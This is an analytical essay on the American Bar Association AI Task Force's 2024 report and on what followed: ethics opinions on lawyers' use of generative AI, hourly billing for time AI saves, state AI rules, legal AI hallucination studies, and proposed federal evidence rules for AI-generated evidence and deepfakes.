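# The American Bar Association AI Task Force's Year 1 Report on AI and the Practice of Law (August 2024)

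## What is the report, who wrote it, and how was it received?

The American Bar Association (ABA) is the largest voluntary association of lawyers in the United States. On 5 August 2024, its Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence released *Addressing the Legal Challenges of AI*, a 41-page report on what AI means for lawyers, judges, law schools and people who need legal help. It is usually called the Year 1 report, after part of its subtitle. Much of it concerns generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. Many lawyers first encountered this technology when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

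Most of the report's advice rests on the Task Force's view that the profession's ethics rules, though not written with AI in mind, are "comprehensive enough to permit the responsible and ethical use of generative AI tools". How far readers can rely on that view depends partly on whose rules these are and on whose behalf the Task Force was speaking.

### Model rules and real ones

The states, not the ABA, license and discipline lawyers, under rules of conduct that a state's highest court generally approves. The ABA supplies a template for those rules, the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, with official comments that explain how to apply each one. The ABA's policy-making body, the House of Delegates, has nearly 600 members, according to Best Law Firms' *ABA Takes Aim at Trump Policies on Law Firms and Immigration*. The House adopted the Model Rules in 1983. They replaced a 1969 Model Code,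 which had followed a set of Canons from 1908, according to the ABA's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* page.

The Model Rules are not binding, but they are the main basis of the state codes that are, as ABA Journal's *New York Makes Itself a 'Model' State* explains. In the ABA's table of adoption dates (2018), New Jersey is first, in July 1984, and Maine is last, in February 2009. California's supreme court waited until 2018 to approve new rules that follow the ABA's numbering, and many of them still differ from the model, according to the law firm Hinshaw's alert *California Adopts New Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018).

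Every later change goes through the same slow process. In February 2026 the ABA adopted a new Model Rule 1.14, on clients who have difficulty making decisions. Two months later a standing committee of Colorado's supreme court discussed it and formed a subcommittee to study whether the committee should recommend that Colorado follow, according to papers attached to the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for the committee's July meeting. The same papers include an order of 17 June 2026 in which Rhode Island's supreme court amended its comment on competence to say that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of "existing and developing technology". The ABA had revised the Model Rules to take account of technology more than a decade before the Year 1 report. The Model Rules therefore govern lawyers in Rhode Island or Colorado only indirectly.

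### The Task Force

Lucy Thomson, a Washington lawyer and cybersecurity engineer, and Laura Possessky, then chair of the ABA's Science & Technology Law Section, suggested the Task Force to Mary Smith when Smith was the ABA's president-elect. The three spent several months working out its scope and membership, according to ABA Journal's *ABA's AI task force will provide lawyers with practical tips*. Smith announced the Task Force at the ABA's annual meeting in Denver in August 2023. It was to make recommendations on the practice of law, access to justice, and laws and regulations, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Democracy under threat, US lawyers told*. The ABA publicly launched it on 28 August, according to Read (2023), *ABA Launches Task Force To Study Promise, Peril Of AI*.

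The Task Force's mission was to address AI's effect on the legal profession, including the ethical implications, to offer insights on developing and using AI in a trustworthy way, and to identify ways of dealing with AI's risks. Thomson chaired the Task Force. She had chaired the same technology section before Possessky and had helped found the ABA's Cybersecurity Legal Task Force, according to Legal News' *ABA forms task force to study impact of AI on legal profession*, which reprinted the ABA's announcement.

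In September 2023 the group had 17 members, a 13-person advisory council and seven special advisors. By the Year 1 report it had grown to 50 people, with 19 members, 24 on the council and the same seven advisors. The advisors were the best-known people in the group, and included Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security; Seth Waxman, a former solicitor general; Michelle Lee, a former head of the Patent and Trademark Office; and Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who has measured how often legal AI products make things up. The council included several sitting and retired judges. According to the report, everyone in the group had deep technology experience, and many were computer scientists or engineers.

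Working groups did most of the work. Ted Claypoole led the group on law practice, James Sandman (a former president of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid) led the one on access to justice, and Roland Trope led the one on risk. Cynthia Cwik led the work on governance, generative AI and legal education. The computer science professor Maura Grossman, Judge Scott Schlegel and the retired judge Herbert Dixon co-chaired the group on courts. Besides producing the report, the Task Force ran a webinar series that year, surveyed law schools, and helped the technology section publish a book with more than 40 contributors. It also commented on a draft of the G7 bar associations' statement on AI, which Smith signed for the United States in March 2024.

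### The document

The first ten of the 41 pages contain a letter from Smith, an overview, acknowledgements and short signed statements by the advisors. The eight subject chapters fill the next 24 pages. The last seven list conferences, podcasts, books, committees and past events from across the ABA, and read more like an annual report than a study.

The chapters cover AI tools in legal practice, the challenges of generative AI, legal ethics, the courts, access to justice, legal education, risk management, and governance, meaning the laws and voluntary standards that apply to AI. The longest chapter, on risk, is five pages, and the chapters on generative AI and legal education are one page each.

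The chapters have no bylines. According to a footnote, the governance chapter derives from one that Cwik, Karen Silverman and Joseph Blass wrote for the new ABA book. For the other chapters, the list of working-group chairs is the best available clue to authorship.

Smith had promised recommendations, but the Year 1 report has no list of them. The closest it comes is four numbered priorities in the chapter on access to justice. Its other advice appears within paragraphs or comes from individual contributors. Ivan Fong, the general counsel of the medical device company Medtronic and one of the seven advisors, urges courts and bar associations to speed up their guidance on AI. Ho asks for public benchmarks of legal AI tools. Grossman and the retired judge Paul Grimm propose changes to the rules of evidence on their own behalf.

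The Year 1 report gave no governing board or rules committee anything to vote on, whereas state bar task forces in New York, New Jersey and Texas made itemised recommendations in 2024. Among the first items in the report of its Taskforce for Responsible AI in the Law, the State Bar of Texas (2024) recommends that the bar's board of directors form a successor task force for 2024–25 and that a committee-review body set up a standing committee on emerging technology. Both items name who has to act, so anyone can check a year later whether they did. The Colorado Bar Association's AI task force likewise made thirteen numbered recommendations in 2026, including model fee agreements and a risk-based way of choosing AI tools. The association's governing board accepted the findings on 12 June, and six weeks later they were on the agenda of the Colorado Supreme Court committee that considers changes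 to the state's ethics rules.

### How much authority it has

On page 5 the Task Force printed a disclaimer. The views in the report are "the opinions of the authors". Neither the House of Delegates nor the ABA's Board of Governors has reviewed or approved them, and readers should not take them for the position of the association. The next paragraph adds that not all Task Force members are authors. This may look like boilerplate, but it marks a real difference, because the ABA does have official positions on AI and the catalogue at the back of the ABA report lists three of them:

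- Resolution 112 (August 2019) urges courts and lawyers to address the ethical and legal issues that arise when lawyers use AI.
- Resolution 700 (February 2022) urges governments not to use pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate how risky it is to release a defendant before trial, unless the data behind them is transparent, public and validated to show an absence of bias.
- Resolution 604 (February 2023) urges organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI to keep it under human oversight, accept accountability for it and be transparent about it.

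All three predate the Task Force, although Thomson had worked on the last. The report accompanying *Resolution 604* called it a critical time for the ABA to set out principles for lawful AI.

A resolution doesn't bind anyone outside the ABA either, but it lets the ABA's leaders act in the association's name. Best Law Firms called a later batch of resolutions on other subjects largely symbolic, but noted that they cleared the way for concrete steps such as litigation. In 2025 the ABA adopted a policy against using AI to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission. According to ABA Journal's *Report from Governmental Affairs*, the ABA now supports the No Fakes Act based on its policy work. The bill, which is in Congress, would make people liable for knowingly distributing such copies. The Year 1 report doesn't give the ABA's lobbyists a mandate of this kind.

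Formal Opinion 512, on the ethics of using generative AI, carries more weight for a practising lawyer than the report does. The ABA's ethics committee issued it on 29 July 2024, a week before the report. Both are only advisory, but courts across the country have cited the committee's formal opinions as persuasive when interpreting their own states' rules, according to the ABA Journal. Guidance from formal opinions can also be added to the Model Rules, a route not open to a task force report. In 2026 the committee asked the House of Delegates to add guidance from four older opinions, the earliest from 2009, to the official comments; the proposals are among the papers sent to the Colorado Supreme Court committee. The Task Force seems to have recognised the opinion's greater weight, since its ethics chapter ends by referring readers to Formal Opinion 512 and to guidance from seven states and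 the District of Columbia.

So the claim that existing rules suffice is, formally, the opinion of some well-qualified people. It has to stand on its reasons.

### Reception in August 2024

The first coverage mainly summarized the report, and different outlets focused on different parts. *How is AI affecting courts and law practice?*, in the ABA's own magazine, ABA Journal, opened with the question of whether the federal evidence rules need to change because of AI, gave Grimm and Grossman's answer, and then covered the other chapters in a few bullet points.

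In Ireland, the Law Society Gazette's *AI raises billing questions for US lawyers* (2024) led with the ethics chapter's warning that lawyers who bill by the hour may not be allowed to charge for the time AI saves them. The Gazette described doing so as a possible breach of the ABA's rules. That is understandable shorthand for Irish readers, but any discipline would come from a state, under that state's version of the rule.

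Among law-library blogs, beSpacific's *ABA Task Force releases report on AI's opportunities, challenges* repeats the announcement and its list of topics, and Criminal Law Library Blog's *ABA Taskforce Report on the Impact of AI* consists mostly of long quotations. None of these four items disputes a finding or examines the evidence behind one. None mentions the disclaimer either, so a reader who relied on them would have thought the Year 1 report spoke for the ABA.

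### The second report and the end of the Task Force

The Task Force released its Year 2 report on 15 December 2025. It is 56 pages long and adds a section on the rule of law to subjects carried over from the first report. According to the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi in LawNext's *AI Has Moved From Experiment to Infrastructure for the Legal Profession* (2025), the main change in outlook was that the Task Force now took lawyers' use of AI for granted and asked how to govern it, whereas a year earlier the profession had argued about whether lawyers should use it at all. The Task Force's largest new piece of work was a set of guidelines for judges, based on the principle that AI may assist judges but never replace their own judgment. Members' individual forecasts for the next two years appear throughout the report.

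Press coverage was wider this time and a little more argumentative. Law360's *ABA Flags AI Fears* (2025) led with the worry that AI will make lawyers "worse at their jobs". The headline attributes the fear to the ABA, but the words come from a question by one member, Claudia Ray of the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, who wondered whether junior lawyers would lose their drafting and research skills. In Above the Law's *Lessons From The ABA's Second Report* (2025), Nicole Black, who works for the legal software company 8am, focused on cost and the gap between firms that can afford good tools and those that cannot. Black also presented figures on AI teaching in law schools as current, but they match those in the Year 1 report, and TaxProf Blog's *ABA Task Force on AI and the Legal Profession Year 2 Report* (2025) dates the underlying survey to 2024.

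Joe Stephens, a public defender and law professor in Texas, made the clearest criticism two months later in a guest column, Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026). The Task Force expected courts to work out case by case who is liable when AI causes harm. Stephens thought that waiting for them to do so could be risky, because the old ideas of fault and intent become harder to apply as AI systems act more independently. His objection is mild and concerns one of the report's many topics.

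The Task Force closed with its second report. (The ABA dates its launch to August 2023, but *American Bar Association's AI Task Force concludes work with new report* (So, 2025) puts it in May.) Its work passed to the ABA Center for Innovation, which had already run a conference on AI and legal practice in 2024. LawNext reported that the Center would be responsible for carrying out the Task Force's findings and recommendations, but the ABA's Governmental Affairs Office, writing in the ABA Journal in 2026, described a more modest role as a central resource for AI-related content, guidance and expertise.

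## What does it tell lawyers and law schools about using AI?

The Task Force's advice to lawyers starts by distinguishing what it calls extractive AI from generative AI. Extractive AI works only from documents that someone has chosen and loaded into it, and doesn't search the internet or speculate about anything outside that set. The Task Force describes generative AI as a "prediction engine" that produces its answer word by word.

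### Extractive and generative AI

Most of the Task Force's examples of AI in practice involve extracting information from documents. A trial team loads the depositions, affidavits and testimony from a complex case into an AI tool, then asks questions that a word search could not answer. Another lawyer loads many years of one judge's decisions and asks how that judge would rule on a current case, with support from the earlier rulings. A company's lawyer asks for every purchasing contract whose limits on liability differ from the standard form, ranked by risk to the company.

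The Task Force says extractive AI is the most common AI tool in law firms and legal departments, but cites no source. One page later, it supposes that all lawyers use AI to check their spelling and grammar, which would make spelling and grammar checkers the most common tool.

The two categories also overlap. When a lawyer asks for contracts with an unusual clause, the answer is in the documents, where the lawyer can check it. A prediction about a judge isn't in any document, so the system has to compose it. Many legal products compose answers by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Such a product is generative AI even though it has a fixed set of documents. The Task Force mentions the technique only as a topic for a future webinar.

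The report includes a figure from Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and one of the special advisors. His team found that legal AI products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers to realistic and challenging questions, some of them from bar exams and appellate litigation. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh, Ho and colleagues, tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, on about 200 questions. All three retrieved legal documents before answering. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Westlaw's tool hallucinated in 33% of its answers and the other two in about 17%, while GPT-4, working without retrieval, did so in 43%.

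Retrieval therefore helped but left a lot of errors. The error rates don't carry over to a search of one case's depositions, because the researchers chose hard questions and a national law library contains many outdated and conflicting authorities. But the study does undermine the idea that a tool is safe because it stays within its documents, since it can still misreport them.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with a retrieval-based product called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or with no AI. Work done with Vincent contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, and work done with o1-preview contained more. This is encouraging for retrieval, but the result isn't comparable with Ho's rates because the experiment measured what students handed in, after any checking they had done. Both studies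 tested models that developers have since replaced.

AI errors still reach courts. By July 2026, one researcher had documented 1,641 legal decisions involving content hallucinated by generative AI, most often fake citations, according to *SB 574* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on lawyers' use of AI. That count can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI.

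### What the ethics rules require

The Task Force's ethics chapter covers a lawyer's duties in three pages. Formal Opinion 512, from the ABA's ethics committee, covers most of the same duties in fifteen pages and is much more exact. Browning and Brescia's *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law* reprints the opinion in full.

The Task Force puts competence first. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their particular AI tool can and can't do. They must also confirm that every citation they give a court exists, is accurate and is appropriate, whether or not the court has its own rule about AI.

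The ethics committee also said that how much checking is enough depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of many long contracts first tests the tool on a smaller set by comparing the summaries with the contracts. If the test goes well, the lawyer need not read every remaining contract. The committee didn't say how large the test should be, and the size matters. If a lawyer checks 50 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 6%, because a tool with that error rate would produce 50 clean summaries about one time in twenty. Over 1,000 contracts, that rate would mean about 60 faulty summaries.

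The committee also wrote that tools designed specifically for law may need less independent checking, particularly if the lawyer has good experience with them. But the products that did badly in the Stanford study, which Formal Opinion 512 cites in a footnote, were designed specifically for law. Testing a tool would be a better guide to how much checking it needs than whether it was designed for law.

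On consulting clients, the two documents differ. The Task Force says flatly that lawyers have a responsibility to explain what technology they are using on a client's matter. The ethics committee thought that this depends on the facts and that disclosure may be unnecessary. A lawyer must tell a client who asks, and must raise the subject unprompted if AI will influence a significant decision, such as an assessment of how a lawsuit is likely to end. (The Task Force names Rule 1.2 here, but the words it quotes about consulting the client come from Rule 1.4.)

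Confidentiality is the duty that a lawyer using a consumer chatbot is most likely to breach by accident. The Task Force warns that a company will probably train its models on users' prompts unless it promises not to, and a client's information could then appear in answers to other people. Lawyers must find out how a tool uses, shares and stores prompts before using it for client work, and they must not reveal client information without informed consent.

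The ethics committee explained what such consent requires for "self-learning" tools, which absorb what users type in. Even if only one firm uses such a tool, information from one client's case may turn up in an answer to a colleague who should not see it. The lawyer must therefore tell the client why they want to use the tool, what information will go into it, how others might use that information against the client, and what the benefits are. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough to obtain this consent.

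This is difficult because the lawyer has to explain the extent of a risk that the committee acknowledged is hard to evaluate. In effect, the committee answered that lawyers can often avoid the problem, because they don't need consent to use a tool for generating ideas if they enter no information about the client. The committee based its conclusion on the technology of July 2024 and expected that changes in the tools might alter it.

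Fabricated evidence raises a question of what a lawyer knows. According to the Task Force, a lawyer whose client has used AI to create a deepfake must question the evidence before offering it to a court or using it in settlement talks. A lawyer also may not claim that genuine evidence is fake. But Model Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers to offer evidence that they *know* to be false, and a lawyer with a convincing fake often won't know. The Task Force's advice to take extra care with clients' evidence is sensible, though it asks for more than the text of that rule does. (Courts' own rules for admitting such evidence are a separate matter.)

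Lawyers are responsible for the people who work for them. The Task Force says a supervising lawyer must make sure that a document an employee drafted with AI is accurate, just as with one drafted by an associate or paralegal. The ethics committee also told managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI, and supervisors to see that staff get training. It extended its earlier advice on outsourcing to cover AI vendors, so a firm should investigate a vendor's reliability and security much as it would with any contractor.

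### Billing for the time AI saves

Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour, and a brief that used to take ten hours now takes three with AI, including the time for writing prompts and checking every citation. Under the rules on fees, the bill should fall from $4,000 to $1,200. A lawyer who still charges $4,000 is billing the client $2,800 for seven hours of work that wasn't done.

The Task Force warned only that keeping the savings from AI "may be a violation" of the Model Rules. The ethics committee said more firmly that lawyers who bill by the hour "must bill for their actual time". It took this rule from a 1993 opinion, written long before generative AI, so hourly billing is a good example of how an existing rule can settle a question about AI.

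The committee also dealt with costs that the Task Force left out. A grammar checker built into a word processor is overhead, so the lawyer normally absorbs its cost. If an outside service charges per use to review one client's contracts, the lawyer can ordinarily pass the actual cost on to that client. A lawyer can't bill for time spent learning a tool that the lawyer will use regularly, but may be able to charge for learning an unfamiliar tool that a client specifically requested, if the lawyer and client agree on it first.

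Flat fees are harder to judge. The Task Force expects AI to lead to more of them, and lawyers have a clear incentive to charge them. At a flat $4,000, the lawyer in the example earns about $1,333 an hour. But the ethics committee wrote that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much quicker.

One can object that a flat fee is the price of a result, and the client gets the same brief as before. If the work had taken twenty hours, the lawyer would have borne the loss. Model Rule 1.5 lists eight factors for judging a fee, and time is only part of one of them; the results and the lawyer's ability also count. The committee supported its point with a Maryland case about a lawyer who charged $1,000 and did little or no work, which is unlike delivering a finished brief. However, the committee wrote only "may", and it applied all eight factors. It also requires lawyers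 to consult clients when AI affects whether a fee is reasonable, so a client can bargain over the price. Even so, a lawyer can't tell from the opinion how much of a saving to pass on.

State bars have since addressed hourly billing. In a 2026 formal opinion, the Alabama State Bar encouraged lawyers to use AI but told them to be open with clients about it so as not to inflate bills, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*. Under the New York State Bar Association's October 2026 guidelines, lawyers may not charge for the time that AI saves or for learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*.

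### Are the Model Rules comprehensive enough?

The best argument for the Task Force's claim is that the Model Rules regulate what lawyers owe to clients and courts, whatever tools they use. A lawyer who files an invented case without checking it has breached the duty of competence, whether the case came from a chatbot or a careless intern. Formal Opinion 512 is good evidence for this view, since the ethics committee drew specific answers on consent, fees and supervision from the existing rules.

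The Task Force wrote that the rules are comprehensive enough to "permit" responsible use, but that doesn't mean lawyers can predict how a state will apply them. In the chapter on generative AI, the Task Force says that uncertainty about discipline under state rules has slowed lawyers' adoption of the technology.

In August 2026 a committee of the New York City Bar Association called for a national framework on AI to be part of the Model Rules. According to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*, the committee concluded that AI tools "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment". Two years earlier, the association's ethics committee had wanted "guardrails and not hard-and-fast restrictions or new rules", as The Daily Record (2024) reported. The association still takes that approach too, and in the same month as the call for a framework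 it issued *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (2026), on using AI to record, transcribe and summarise conversations with people who aren't clients.

States have begun to write their own frameworks, so consistency is a better argument for a national one than the principle the City Bar committee stated. That principle doesn't by itself show a need for new rules, because the ABA's ethics committee had already written in 2024 that AI tools cannot replace a lawyer's judgment.

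California has gone furthest. In August 2025 its supreme court directed the State Bar to consider moving its AI guidance into the state's conduct rules and issuing further guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little or no human prompting. The resulting proposals are the first AI-specific changes proposed to California's ethics rules, according to ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*. They affect six rules, and the second round of public comment closed on 6 August 2026.

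The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mostly adds or revises comments, and reports that the State Bar's drafting committee agreed with the Task Force that the current rules "already provide guidance". One proposed comment would clarify when entering confidential information into an AI system counts as "revealing" it, which lawyers may not do and which the current wording leaves unclear. It would count if there is a substantial risk that someone will use the information in a way that conflicts with the duty of confidentiality.

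California's legislature unanimously passed Senate Bill 574, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk*, and the governor signed it. From 1 January 2027, lawyers in the state may use generative AI to assist them but may not delegate the practice of law to it. They must take reasonable steps to verify its output and must personally verify every citation in a court filing. That includes citations from a paralegal or an old brief, as the law firm Holland & Knight pointed out in an alert described in Carolino's (2026) *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*.

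California's statute imposes a stricter duty than Model Rule 3.3, which forbids *knowingly* making a false statement of law to a court. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot and cites a fake case in a filing may not have known that it was fake. The ABA's ethics committee covered such mistakes by relying on the duty of competence and arguing that even an unintentional misstatement can involve misrepresentation under another rule, an argument that California's statute makes unnecessary.

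The statute may also be stricter about confidentiality than Formal Opinion 512, which allows a client to give informed consent. In July, before the bill's final amendments, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as requiring lawyers to keep nonpublic information out of public AI systems, with no stated exception for a client who consents.

Elsewhere, bar associations have kept to guidance. The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved its guidelines on 31 October 2026. They are meant to ensure that humans make legal decisions, avoid the unauthorised practice of law and reduce bias, according to Katz (2026), in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*. The New York State Bar Association's 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains twenty guidelines. Several cover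 subjects missing from the Task Force's ethics chapter, such as conflicts of interest, soliciting clients and "systems authorized to act". Its three recommendations are to adopt the guidelines, update them periodically and coordinate them with existing professional guidance. In the dispute over new rules, the state bar is therefore closer to the Task Force than to the City Bar committee.

Florida's bar is considering an advisory opinion on AI agents, according to Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. Under the proposal, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Clients should know when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. Lawyers should also warn clients that chats with an outside AI service may not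 be privileged (protected from disclosure in court). A bar committee is due to vote in the second week of December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

The Florida proposal would go a little further than Formal Opinion 512. In 2024 the ABA's ethics committee wrote that lawyers may not leave it to AI tools *alone* to negotiate a client's claims. That leaves room for an agent that negotiates while a lawyer watches, which Florida's "never" would rule out. Agents are the hardest case for the Task Force's claim, since its discussion of supervision concerns associates, paralegals and assistants who use AI. Software that reads email, schedules meetings and records them without waiting for a prompt gives a lawyer fewer chances to check its work. Florida's bar is nevertheless addressing agents through an advisory opinion rather than a new rule.

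Events since 2024 therefore support a modest version of the claim. The old rules cover most of the conduct that has caused trouble, and submitting a fake citation was already a breach before any state mentioned AI. The rules have been less useful as guidance on exactly what lawyers should do, and California decided this was reason enough to legislate on court filings.

### What law schools were doing

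The Task Force wants law schools to teach students what AI can and can't do, how to use it effectively and how it affects their ethical duties, alongside traditional skills such as judgment and problem-solving. As evidence that schools are adapting, the chapter on legal education cites a survey completed by 29 law school deans or faculty members. Of these, 55% reported classes dedicated to AI, 83% reported opportunities such as clinics where students can learn to use AI tools, and 85% were considering changes to the curriculum.

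If each of the 29 respondents answered for a different school, 55% is 16 schools and 83% is 24. The last figure, 85%, doesn't match any whole number out of 29, since 24 is 83% and 25 is 86%. A few people probably skipped that question, because 23 out of 27 and 22 out of 26 both round to 85%.

In the letter that opens the Year 1 report, Mary Smith describes the results differently from the chapter. She writes that 55% of schools are "increasingly incorporating AI into their curricula", while the chapter reports that they offer dedicated AI classes, a stronger commitment than some mention of AI in an existing course. She also describes the opportunities at 83% of schools as "extra-curricular", where the chapter has "curricular".

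The sample is a larger problem, because only 29 of the just under 200 ABA-approved law schools responded, or about 15%. Schools with an AI course had more reason to answer, which would push the percentages up, though the survey can't show by how much. The true share of approved schools with AI classes could be anywhere from about 8%, if the 16 that reported them were the only ones, to about 93%, if every school that didn't respond had them too. The survey is decent evidence that some law schools had moved quickly by 2024, but it can't support the Task Force's general statement that law schools "are increasingly incorporating AI into their curricula". It also can't show an increase without an earlier survey to compare it with.

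## What does it say about courts and people without lawyers?

Many judges have made their own rules about AI, which lawyers must follow in addition to their profession's ethics rules. Judges usually set these rules by standing order, which applies to everyone who appears in that judge's court. The ABA Task Force reported that judges around the country had issued dozens of these orders by August 2024, and criticised them as "inconsistent and often vague". It thought the orders might discourage lawyers and self-represented litigants, the people who go to court without a lawyer, from using helpful AI tools.

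### Standing orders and invented citations

The complaint about vagueness is understandable, because an order to disclose any use of AI, read literally, covers the grammar checker in a word processor. A lawyer with cases before several judges may also have to keep track of a different definition of AI for each one.

However, the Task Force gave no evidence that the orders discouraged people from using AI, and use has grown since. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, and use might have grown faster without the orders, but any deterrent effect can't have been very strong.

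The argument for the orders is that courts keep receiving invented citations. Williams gives two totals, more than 1,500 cases in the abstract and more than 2,293 logged incidents in the text. Lawyers already had a duty to check their citations, so an order does little more than remind them. It can do more for self-represented litigants, who have no ethics code and may not know that a chatbot can make up a case. New York's rules on signing court papers already apply to every party, but an order warns these litigants before they file.

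In March 2026 New York's court system adopted a policy, effective on 1 June, that permits AI and offers a model rule for judges to adopt. Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI must understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations", review the filing carefully and make sure nothing in it is fabricated. By signing the filing, they certify that they have reviewed it. The model rule should warn filers about AI while making judges' orders more consistent, though each judge still decides whether to adopt it.

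Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, doubts that careful review can achieve what the rule requires. Someone with a legal database can check whether a citation in the document is fabricated. But if the tool missed the case that controls the dispute, nothing in the document shows the omission, and the only way to find it is to redo the research. A self-represented litigant is unlikely to manage that, yet faces the same expectations as a lawyer wherever a judge adopts the model rule.

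### AI in judges' chambers

The Year 1 report noted only that there were "diverse opinions" about judges' own use of AI and a need for debate. The Task Force's courts working group took a position on the issue in its 2025 guidelines for judges.

New York's courts, like those guidelines, allow AI only as an assistant. An advisory committee there concluded that a judge may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment, and should validate the output before relying on it. The court system's interim policy is stricter about tools. It treats general-purpose AI as unsuitable for legal writing and research because such tools may invent citations or analysis. It also requires AI training for all judges and staff. In a recent survey cited by Williams, more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded used at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research.

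### The Grimm–Grossman proposals

Courts also have to decide when a jury may see evidence that AI produced or may have produced. Sometimes both sides agree that the evidence came from AI, as with a facial recognition match, but dispute whether the software was right. In other cases one side offers a recording as genuine and the other calls it a deepfake, a realistic fabrication made with AI. The retired judge Paul Grimm and Professor Maura Grossman proposed a change to the Federal Rules of Evidence for each situation, and the Task Force summarised both proposals.

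Rule 901 requires a party to show that an item is what the party claims it is. For the output of a process or system, Rule 901(b)(9) calls for evidence that the process produces an accurate result. Grimm and Grossman would replace "accurate" with "valid and reliable", because an unreliable process can still give an accurate result some of the time. The party offering AI output would have to describe the software and show that it produced valid and reliable results in that instance. For a facial recognition match, the party would presumably need evidence that the program performs consistently well on images like the one in the case. Grimm and Grossman also urged judges to apply the Rule 702 test for expert witnesses, under which the judge examines the method before the jury hears the conclusion.

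Courts currently apply two ordinary tests to suspected deepfakes, and both favour letting the jury decide. Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. Under Rule 403, the judge may then exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice *substantially* outweighs how much the item helps to prove something (its probative value).

Grimm and Grossman's new Rule 901(c) would change the order of proof. The challenger would first have to show that the item is more likely than not fabricated or altered. If the challenger succeeded, the party offering it would have to show that its probative value outweighs its likely prejudicial effect.

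Suppose a tenant sues her landlord and offers a phone recording in which he threatens to change the locks. He says he never made the call and that someone cloned his voice. Under the current rules, she can meet Rule 901(a)'s authentication requirement by testifying that she recorded the call and knows his voice. The judge is unlikely to exclude the recording under Rule 403, because the threat is central to the case. The jury hears the recording, his denial and any expert he can afford.

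Under the proposed Rule 901(c), he first has to persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not fabricated. His phone records show no call that evening, and she can't produce the original file. If the judge puts the chance of fabrication at 40%, his challenge fails and the current rules apply. If the judge puts it at 60%, she has to show that the recording's value as evidence outweighs the prejudice to him. She would probably lose, because a recording that is probably fake proves little, but a convincing threat could still sway the jury.

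Making the challenger present proof first limits what lawyers call the liar's dividend, the advantage a dishonest party gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. But a challenger may need a forensic expert and access to the other side's device, and a self-represented litigant may have neither.

Grimm and Grossman proposed this while maintaining that the current rules are adaptable enough to handle deepfakes without a higher standard of proof for admission. These positions are mostly consistent. Ordinary evidence would still face only the low bar in Rule 901(a), so parties wouldn't have to prove that every phone video is real. The extra procedure would apply only once a challenger had shown that an item was probably fake. The proposal does raise the bar for those items, because Rule 403 makes the opponent show that prejudice substantially outweighs probative value, whereas Rule 901(c) would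 make the party offering the item show that probative value outweighs prejudice. The Task Force's summary calls this step a balancing under Rule 403, which obscures this reversal of the burden.

Michael Chertoff, one of the task force's special advisors, was less confident in the existing rules and wrote in the Year 1 report that those on authentication would need adapting.

### What the rule-makers did

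In August 2024 the Task Force described the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules as taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Within a year, that committee recommended publishing for comment a new Rule 707 to cover evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). The rule would apply the Rule 702 test to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, which is close to what Grimm and Grossman had urged. Rule 702 already applies when an expert presents a program's conclusion, but without the new rule a party might avoid the test by calling a technician who ran the program without knowing how it works.

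The Justice Department cast the only vote against the proposal, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Two hearings and more than 70 written comments followed, according to the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). A few commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Grimm and Grossman (2026) wrote in January to support the rule, which they thought would help address concerns about whether the current rules could handle AI evidence.

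In May the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) rewrote proposed Rule 707 and then decided not to advance it. Most commenters had found "machine-generated" too broad, so the new version covers only AI. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. The party offering the evidence would also have to give notice before trial. Any further step would require another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest effective date more than three years away.

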